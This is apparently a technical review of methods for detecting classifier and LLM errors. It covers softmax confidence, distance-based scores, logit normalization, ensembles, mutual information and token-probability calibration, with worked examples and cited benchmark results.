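Distance scores work well for many unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The MSP rejected 32% of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. The full method, which also combines several layers and slightly alters each input, rejected 96%. Distances also work well with pretrained networks. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) includes a test of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, in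 which the distance to nearby training images had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.962 for the MSP.

However, a classifier can misclassify inputs close to the training data and correctly classify inputs far from it. Shin and Kim measured how well such scores detect errors on 77 altered or unusually difficult versions of ImageNet, in which all images belong to known classes. The table shows the average AUROC.

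| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The MSP performed best on all three networks. Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing on the vision transformer but fairly good on the other two. One possible reason for such differences, given in *CORE* (2026), is that covariance estimates become unreliable when there are many features. *CORE* also found that feature-based OOD detectors lost the most accuracy when moved from convolutional networks to transformers, whereas *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found distance-based ones comparatively robust on transformers. Anyone using a distance score should therefore test it on the network in question.

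### Repairing the score with the logits alone

Sometimes the logits contain a good ranking that the MSP fails to use. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate network whose selective accuracy never exceeded 95% at any MSP threshold, is an example. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested many alternative scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found considerable improvements for 58 of them. The best score on average subtracts the mean logit from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size called the p-norm, and takes the largest result:

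$$s = \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{\left(\sum_{k}|z_k-\bar z|^{p}\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses p using labelled images held out from training, and fewer than 500 were enough for near-optimal results on ImageNet. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55% of inputs with an error rate of 2%.

A larger p makes the score depend more on the top few classes. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives one image a logit of 7.5 for its top class and 0 for all the others. It gives a second image logits of 8 and 7 for its top two classes and −5 for the rest. The top two classes are much closer in the second image, yet its MSP is 0.73, while the first image's is only 0.64 because its 999 small probabilities add up. With p = 5, the normalized scores are 1.00 for the first image and 0.90 for the second, which reverses the order.

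Cattelan and Silva's results suggested that poor ranking came from underconfidence, not the overconfidence they had expected. Networks with very high maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) tended to rank their errors well, while those with more moderate MSPs tended to benefit from normalization. The researchers suspect that training techniques such as label smoothing, which assigns some probability to wrong classes, cause the underconfidence, but they did not establish this.

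After normalization, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined its area under the risk-coverage curve. Galil and colleagues ranked errors by MSP, so some of the puzzling differences they found between pretrained networks may come from that choice of score. Normalization also helped on corrupted images. At the second of five corruption levels, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. To get back to 81%, it had to reject 48% of the images using the MSP, or 41% using the normalized score.

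### What the features add to the MSP

For other errors, the features may contain evidence that the MSP does not use. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features, and the MSP reduces them to one number. For any given image, a small change to the features affects the MSP most along one direction in this 768-dimensional space and has almost no effect along the 767 perpendicular directions. This is only a local property, since the sensitive direction differs between images, and it is equally true of any other single score that varies smoothly with the features. The MSP therefore discards information, but only an experiment can show whether that information helps to detect errors.

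Shin and Kim tested this by varying how they measured distances between images. Used alone, distances to training images of the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distances to all training images. This advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distances with the MSP. They argue that such distances mostly reflect how well the features separate the classes, which the logits already capture.

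Their method, CANARY, is meant to measure what remains:

1. It takes the features of all correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It removes these, leaving 256 directions for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance in the leftover directions to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
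3. It converts the MSP and the distance into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, which puts them on the same scale. These are s_m and s_r, and higher values mean more confidence.
4. It combines them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.8. An image with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02 gets a score of −1.19, while one with s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.5 gets −0.87. The first image has the higher MSP but ranks lower because it looks far more unusual for its predicted class.

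The first step, removing directions, matters less than the theory suggests. Varying the share removed from 0% to 90% changed the combined score's AUROC by at most 0.0021. Shin and Kim explain that combining the distance with the MSP already discounts the information they share, but this also means most of the benefit does not depend on isolating the leftover directions.

CANARY matched or improved on the MSP's e-AURC in 382 of 385 test conditions, which covered five networks and the 77 altered versions of ImageNet. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, but most gains were small too. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4. Swin-B, another transformer, had one of the larger gains, from 0.820 to 0.839 on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

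CANARY's gains were smaller when the MSP was better. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning, whose MSPs had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on ordinary ImageNet images. On the altered images, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.0008 for the first version and 0.0042 for the second. A user can therefore estimate the likely benefit before building anything. However, the 19 methods they compared with CANARY did not include Cattelan and Silva's normalization, so it is unclear how much of the gain on weaker networks that simpler method would also achieve.

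CANARY cannot catch an error whose features look typical of the wrong class. ImageNet classifiers may be making this kind of error when they label viceroy butterflies as monarchs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that ImageNet's validation labels are often wrong, so some other confident predictions counted as errors may be correct.

### Checking CLIP with a second network

A second network may distinguish images that look alike in the first network's features. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to check CLIP's predictions in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*. For each class, they averaged DINOv2's feature vectors for 16 labelled images to make a prototype. When CLIP predicts a class, their method measures the similarity between the image's DINOv2 features and that class's prototype, then adds it to CLIP's MSP.

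Across ten datasets, the average AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.822 to 0.870. The similarity alone reached only 0.772, so it works best as a supplement to the MSP. Using CLIP's own image features instead of DINOv2's gave 0.847, which suggests about half the gain came from comparing images with images and the rest from the second network. The gain varied by task, with AUROC rising from 0.859 to 0.951 on flowers but hardly changing on cars.

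Dong and colleagues also used the labelled images to improve CLIP's predictions. Letting the prototypes influence the predicted class raised average accuracy from 64% to 76%. The AUROC fell to 0.843, but the area under the risk-coverage curve improved from 0.168 to 0.112 because there were fewer errors to detect. For someone with a few labelled images per class, improving the predictions may be more useful than flagging errors.

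### What each score needs

| Score | Access to the model | Data needed for setup |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest class probability | None |
| Maximum logit or energy | Raw logits | None |
| Normalized logits | Logits or all class probabilities | A few hundred labelled images |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Labelled training images |
| CANARY | Features and MSP | Labelled training and validation images |
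| CLIP with a second network | CLIP's MSP and the second network's features | 1 to 16 labelled images per class |

Normalization works without the raw logits because the log class probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which disappears when the mean is subtracted. The maximum logit depends on that constant, so the probabilities are not enough to recover it. After setup, CANARY also has to keep its reference features, which take up about 0.6 GB for ImageNet with ViT-B/16.

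## Do ensembles of pretrained classifiers detect errors better than one model?

An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same input and combines their predictions. When the classifiers come from a pretrained network, the ensemble usually separates its errors from its correct predictions slightly better than one model does. Most of this benefit comes from the averaged softmax confidence. Disagreement between the classifiers, used alone, detects errors less well than the averaged confidence does.

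### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. Each network trains separately on the same data, but starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' class probabilities.

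Averaging the members' probabilities can change which predictions look doubtful. Suppose one network has an MSP of 0.90 on image A and 0.95 on image B, so it ranks A as the riskier prediction. Two other members both give the first network's predicted class a probability of 0.90 on image A, but they give its predicted class only 0.55 and 0.30 on image B. The average is 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, so the ensemble ranks B as riskier.

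Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network on each training pass and is normally disabled after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on, runs the same input many times and averages the results.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both require a lot of computation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used ten members for a deep ensemble and 100 passes for Monte Carlo dropout in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet model and about 25 hours for an ensemble.

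### What disagreement measures

An ensemble could help in two ways. Its averaged MSP may be a better confidence score than one member's, or the disagreement between members may carry extra information about what the network has not learned. The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information (MI). For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, it is:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

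H is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Researchers usually treat the entropy of the average as total uncertainty, the members' mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. The table shows worked examples for three inputs, with two classes and two ensemble members.

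| Member 1 | Member 2 | Averaged MSP | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

On the first input, each member is confident but they contradict each other, so the MI is 0.37 nats. On the second, both members find the classes equally likely, so the MI is zero. The averaged MSP is 0.5 for both inputs, which correctly marks both predictions as doubtful. The MI is also zero on the third input, where both members are 99% confident, so a detector that used only MI would rank the second prediction among its safest.

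The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' mean entropy plus the MI, so it rises when individual members are unsure and when they disagree with each other. Neither this entropy nor the MI helps if all members are confident in the same wrong class.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* makes a similar comparison but perturbs one network's input instead of training several networks. Across 13 pretrained models, a score for how consistently the network kept its decision detected errors less well than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.865. On models trained directly on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over altered copies of each image did slightly better than the MSP, with 0.939 against 0.920.

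### Why fine-tuned members may be too similar

Ensemble members that start from different random weights can end up as quite different networks. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) explains that members fine-tuned from one checkpoint, or saved set of pretrained weights, tend to settle in the same loss basin, a region of similar weights that all fit the training data well. These members make similar predictions, so averaging them helps less than averaging networks trained from scratch.

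*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists what can differ between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained BERT: the random starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the training examples, and dropout. In practice, the weights stay close to where they began. Adding a lot of noise to the weights makes the ensemble members more diverse but damages what they learned in pretraining.

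Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, measured this trade-off with a four-member ensemble that classified flowers. Before fine-tuning, they changed part of each member's pretrained weights by random percentages. Changes of about 1% gave an accuracy of 94.8% and an average MI of 0.039. Changes of about 10% raised the MI to 0.106 but cut accuracy to 76.3%.

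More disagreement between an ensemble's members does not necessarily make rejection more useful. In *Transfer learning for ensembles* (2022), an ensemble made by fine-tuning had a disagreement score of 0.087, while one trained with a different loss had 0.168. Rejecting the most uncertain inputs raised the accuracy of both to 93.3%. This was a gain of 2.8 percentage points for the fine-tuned ensemble and 4.8 points for the more diverse one, which had started with lower accuracy.

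Large networks may also disagree less for a reason unrelated to fine-tuning. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that ensemble disagreement collapsed as networks got wider, including in vision transformers. He suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it, so two large networks would differ less than two small ones, much as the average of 100 dice rolls varies less than the average of two. He recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into diverse parts.

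Hofman and colleagues' results fit the idea that shared pretraining reduces the benefit of ensembling. On CIFAR-10, where all members trained from scratch, a deep ensemble cut the error rate, averaged across all levels of rejection, from about 0.7% to 0.3%. On ImageNet, where all members started from the same pretrained weights, the average error rate fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. The two tests also used different datasets and networks, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Both reductions combine the effect of the ensemble's higher accuracy with any improvement in how it ranks predictions by uncertainty.

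The gains can disappear when members share most of their weights. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ensembles of five output layers on one shared network had an AUROC of 0.854, against 0.851 for a single output layer. Hofman and colleagues tried ten output layers on a shared network, which did worse than the ordinary single model at selective prediction on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among the output layers was no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) proposes training the output layers to make different predictions on extra inputs, which improved their uncertainty estimates.

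Disagreement among Monte Carlo dropout's members also may not reflect missing knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty should increase when a network has less training data, but in *BatchEnsemble* (2020), dropout's members disagreed by the same amount whether the network had trained on all of CIFAR-10, half of it or a fifth. Dropout also did slightly worse than one ordinary model at selective prediction in both of Hofman and colleagues' tests. Turkoglu and colleagues found that dropout lowered the accuracy of pretrained vision transformers on all four datasets tested.

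### LoRA and singular value ensembles

Turkoglu and colleagues' study tests cheaper ways to build several members from one pretrained network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices B and A:

$$W_m = W + B_m A_m$$

In a LoRA ensemble, all members share the pretrained weight matrix W, but each has its own low-rank correction. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction adds 12,288 parameters per member, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

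A singular value ensemble is smaller still. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each one. The ensemble freezes U and V and trains a separate Σ for each member:

$$W_m = U\,\Sigma_m V^{\top}$$

This adds 768 strengths for the same matrix, plus a similar number of bias terms. Each member uses the directions learned in pretraining but weights them differently. With eight BERT members, the method increased the number of parameters by 1.0%, compared with 10.3% for LoRA and 700% for a deep ensemble. It saves storage but not computation, because each input still needs eight passes.

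The main tests used ensembles of four small vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy and how well the MSP separated CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC with CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all weights fine-tuned | 82.1% | 0.766 |
| One model, singular values fine-tuned | 82.6% | 0.776 |
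| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6% | 0.750 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.4% | 0.792 |
| Singular value ensemble | 85.6% | 0.816 |
| LoRA ensemble | 88.2% | 0.828 |

The LoRA ensemble did best, but part of its lead may come from better fine-tuning rather than ensembling, because the comparison does not include a LoRA model on its own. The two effects can be separated for singular value fine-tuning, where changing the method raised the AUROC by 0.010 and going from one member to four added another 0.040. On a dataset of textures, the fine-tuning method mattered far more for accuracy. One model with fine-tuned singular values was 78.4% accurate, compared with 65.4% for a deep ensemble of four fully fine-tuned models.

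The choice of pretrained network can matter more than any of these methods. Fort and colleagues' larger vision transformer, pretrained on labeled images, reached 0.919 on the same pair of datasets without an ensemble, though its pretraining data included CIFAR-10's classes.

In an appendix, Turkoglu and colleagues compare averaged maximum softmax probability (MSP) with mutual information (MI) for rejecting misclassified CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the error rate among the images that are not rejected.

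| Ensemble and score | No rejection | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, MSP | 14.9% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble, MI | 14.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 0.034 |
| Singular value ensemble, MSP | 14.2% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 0.028 |
| Singular value ensemble, MI | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.4% | 4.9% | 0.035 |

For both ensembles, ranking by MI left more than one and a half times as many errors at 70% coverage. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors caused by aleatoric uncertainty, which MI does not measure. The test shows which ensemble score is better, but it includes no single model, so we can't tell from it whether the ensemble beats one model's MSP.

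They also conclude that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection, but their figures only partly support this. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, MI had an AUROC of 0.825 for the deep ensemble, compared with 0.819 for the entropy of the averaged prediction. For the singular value ensemble, entropy did better, at 0.839 compared with 0.827. All the appendix results come from a single run, so differences this small could be chance.

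The amount of disagreement was a poor guide to its usefulness. On familiar images, the singular value ensemble's average MI was 0.007, about one sixteenth of the deep ensemble's 0.110. But its MI ranked errors and unfamiliar images about as well as the deep ensemble's did. Detection only requires disagreement to be higher on the inputs that need flagging.

### Different disagreement measures change the ranking

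Hofman and colleagues tried two alternatives to mutual information for measuring disagreement, using the same trained models. The Brier version replaces entropy with one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and the zero-one version uses one minus the largest probability.

The zero-one version measures no disagreement when every member picks the same class, even if their confidence differs. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), their MI is 0.06 nats but their zero-one disagreement is zero. Members pick the same class on most inputs, including unfamiliar ones. When a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was used to detect CIFAR-100 images, MI had an AUROC of 0.901, the Brier version 0.893, and the zero-one version 0.799.

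Which method appears better can also depend on the measure. One ImageNet test compared Monte Carlo dropout with BatchEnsemble, whose members share weights but rescale them differently. Dropout was better at detecting unfamiliar images with MI (AUROC of 0.840 against 0.818) but worse with the Brier version (0.759 against 0.787).

Another method in the benchmark, the credal wrapper, reuses the deep ensemble's ten trained networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, then measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC for detecting clearly unfamiliar images from 0.928 to 0.952. A weak result for an ensemble's disagreement may therefore be due to the formula used to measure disagreement as much as to the networks.

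This choice mattered much less for selective prediction, where Hofman and colleagues ranked inputs by total uncertainty. For most methods, the three versions gave nearly the same results. The main exception was the ensemble of output layers on ImageNet, whose AURC improved from 0.098 to 0.075 with the averaged MSP instead of entropy. The MSP is therefore a sensible default for error detection, but users should check it against entropy on their own data.

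### Would a larger single model do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble beats its own members but argue that a larger single model can provide the same benefits, including better uncertainty estimates. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on new or corrupted images of the same classes.

Abe and colleagues first examined whether disagreement among ensemble members provides separate evidence that an image is shifted. Members of deep ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but they were also individually less confident on them. Among familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the amount of disagreement was almost identical. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own confidence.

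Their next argument uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, for which lower is better. An ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their predictions. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the first class is right, their scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble predicts (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.50, which is lower than that average by the variance, 0.32. Disagreement therefore measures how much the ensemble improves on its members' average score.

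Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same overall Brier score, and calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles. Disagreement thus seems to mark images that a better network would improve on, whether or not that network is an ensemble.

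*Agree to Disagree* argues that Jensen's inequality, the usual explanation for ensembles, does not explain why deep ensembles work. The inequality guarantees that, for measures such as the Brier score, the averaged prediction has no more loss than the members have on average. Beating the average member is a weak standard, since the best member may also beat it. This objection does not affect the correlations that Abe and colleagues measured.

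Ding, Cao and Luo defend ensembles for selective prediction more directly in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*. They found that most of the improvement came from ambiguous inputs on which the members diverged, which makes sense because averaging identical predictions changes nothing. They then proved that, under certain assumptions, an ensemble has lower selective risk than a member at every coverage within some range. But the proof compares an ensemble with one of its members, so it does not rule out a larger single model doing equally well.

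A single network designed to estimate uncertainty can also detect errors almost as well as an ensemble. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes a network that combines several expert opinions in one pass. On CIFAR-10, a five-member deep ensemble detected misclassifications slightly better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.3% against the single network's 99.2%. The single network was much better at recognizing images of house numbers as unfamiliar, at 91.6% against 84.8%.

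Still, a larger model does not reliably rank errors better. Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ImageNet classifiers' accuracy and how well their MSP detected errors, measured by AUROC. Abe and colleagues focused on probability scores and accuracy, which a model can improve without ranking its remaining errors better. They also acknowledged that training a single model to match an ensemble is not always easy. Someone who already has a good pretrained classifier may find it easier to add a second one.

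### Pairing a large model with a small one

Zhou and colleagues' Asymmetric Duos make that addition cheap. They pair a large classifier with a much smaller "sidekick" that has its own pretraining and fine-tuning. One example combines a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and a network with 9 million, which adds about 11% to the computation. The duo adds the two models' logits after multiplying each set by a fixed weight:

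$$z_{\text{duo}} = w_{\text{large}}\, z_{\text{large}} + w_{\text{small}}\, z_{\text{small}}$$

The user fits the two weights on validation data, which takes seconds. Suppose the task has two classes, and the weights are 0.8 for the large model and 0.4 for the sidekick. If the large model's logits are 5 and 3, its own MSP is 0.88. A sidekick with logits of 1 and 4 predicts the other class. The combined logits are 4.4 and 4.0, so the prediction stays the same but the MSP falls to 0.60.

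Zhou and colleagues paired four large models with many smaller "sidekick" models, combined each pair's logits using fitted weights, and tested the pairs on five image test sets. These pairs, called Duos, had a higher AUROC for error detection than the large model alone in almost every case, even with very small sidekicks. Accuracy, ranking and selective prediction improved by up to 10–15% in relative terms, for 10–20% more computation. The fitted weights were important because averaging the logits equally often made accuracy worse when the sidekick was very small.

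One experiment tested whether the gains came only from better predictions by keeping the large model's predicted class and using the duo, which adds a less accurate "sidekick" model, only to calculate confidence. The AUROC rose by a similar amount, which shows that a less accurate model can help find a more accurate model's errors. The baseline was the large model's MSP after temperature scaling. Cattelan and Silva's logit normalization can also improve ranking without a sidekick, so comparing the duo with it would show how much the second model adds.

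A sidekick may help detect errors that another copy of the large model would miss, because its design and pretraining are different. Dong and colleagues apply the same idea when they use DINOv2 to check CLIP, as do methods that compare answers from different LLMs. A system could save more computation by running the second model only on inputs where the first is uncertain.

Even very different networks can share most of their errors. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) combined six networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, including convolutional networks and large pretrained transformers. No ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single model. The most accurate ensemble misclassified about 68 of 1,600 test images, and all six networks misclassified the same 52 images. Disagreement can help detect those shared errors only if the networks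 choose different wrong classes or differ in confidence.

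## How well do token probabilities predict whether an LLM's answer is correct?

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter works like a classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP). In capable models, it separates right answers from wrong ones well. The signal is weaker for free-text answers, because their probability also depends on length and wording. It is weaker still when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it.

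### Answering with a single letter

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave LLMs with 800 million to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and compared the probability of each letter with how often it was the correct answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

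The letters' probabilities only compare the listed options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. CLIP has a similar weakness when the right class name is missing from its list. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, warn that LLMs also tend to favour labels that were common in their pretraining data, so high confidence in a common label may partly reflect its frequency.

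Most of the models in the 2022 tests were base models, trained only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training. This often includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, when there are two options and their logits differ by 5, that temperature lowers the MSP from 0.993 to 0.88.

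OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on questions from US medical licensing exams. Among answers with an average probability of about 0.96, 93% of GPT-4's were correct, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's.

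Poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with prompts that asked for a letter and no explanation. Most models were clearly overconfident. The table shows how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the answers of seven of the 14 models.

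| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy correlated with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues therefore expected that as models improved, their confidence would better separate right answers from wrong ones but would not become better calibrated. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated. The difference may come partly from the weakest LLMs. Falcon 7B, for example, was close to guessing, so it had little knowledge for its confidence to reflect. Accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a given model's MSP will work, since AUROC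 ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 among the four models with accuracy between 67% and 69%.

The maximum logit predicted correctness less well than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for 10 of the 12 models where it was available, much as it does for ordinary errors in image classifiers. Plaut and colleagues also tested selective prediction, giving one point for each right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of one or two points for each wrong answer. A threshold chosen from just 20 labelled questions improved scores substantially.

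### From one token to a whole answer

For a free-text answer s with T tokens, the sequence probability multiplies each token's probability given the question x and the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Every factor is at most 1, so each extra token can only lower the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, although the model was equally sure at every step. Length normalization takes the T-th root, which is the same as averaging the log-probabilities:

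$$P(s \mid x)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\right)$$

Both answers now score 0.9. However, normalization can hide a low-probability token among high-probability ones. Suppose a model names a city with a probability of 0.3. As a one-token answer, the city scores 0.3 with or without normalization. If the model puts it in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.27 but the normalized score is 0.88, even though the city's probability is still 0.3.

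Neither score accounts for paraphrases. In an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and that on another question the model gives "1912" a probability of 0.55 and "1913" a probability of 0.45. A detector that scores only the most likely answer to each question would flag "Paris" before "1912", even though the model puts 95% of its probability on Paris and splits it almost evenly between the two years. Lettered options avoid this problem because each option has only one form.

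### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) turns a free-text answer into a multiple-choice question. The model answers the question, then receives a new prompt containing the question, its proposed answer, and two lettered options, true and false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the letter for "true". A common variant uses yes or no instead and divides the probability of "yes" by the total for both words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score comes from a single token, so it doesn't automatically fall as the answer gets longer.

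The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, predicting a missing word, mathematical word problems and programming. For the largest model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without solved examples in the prompt, however, calibration was poor and P(True) typically stayed near 0.5. Including twenty examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly improved results on short answers, but helped less on code and word problems.

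Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it rates as valid, or that it may be overconfident about them. Later evidence supports the overconfidence explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

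The 2022 paper also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. When a model was trained only on trivia, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.606 on a task that involved predicting missing words. Including that task in the training raised the AUROC to 0.853.

### Why post-training upsets calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many chat models were overconfident.

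Their explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely meaning for a set of questions, but that meaning is right for only 60% of them. The model would predict its training text better if it lowered that probability, so pretraining should remove the error, provided the model can predict which meanings it is likely to produce before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective. Reinforcement learning rewards preferred or correct answers and lacks a comparable pressure to keep the probabilities accurate. Results from three versions of Mistral 7B fit this account. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of better and worse answers made calibration significantly worse.

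Much recent post-training rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident during this training and that their overconfidence got worse. On mathematics, every model it evaluated had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3.

Reinforcement learning may affect ranking less than calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more accurate but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.806 to 0.809. Its ECE fell slightly, but only because accuracy had moved closer to the model's high confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the test cannot show how the earlier rounds affected its ranking. Supervised fine-tuning afterwards restored good calibration.

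### When a likely answer is a correct one

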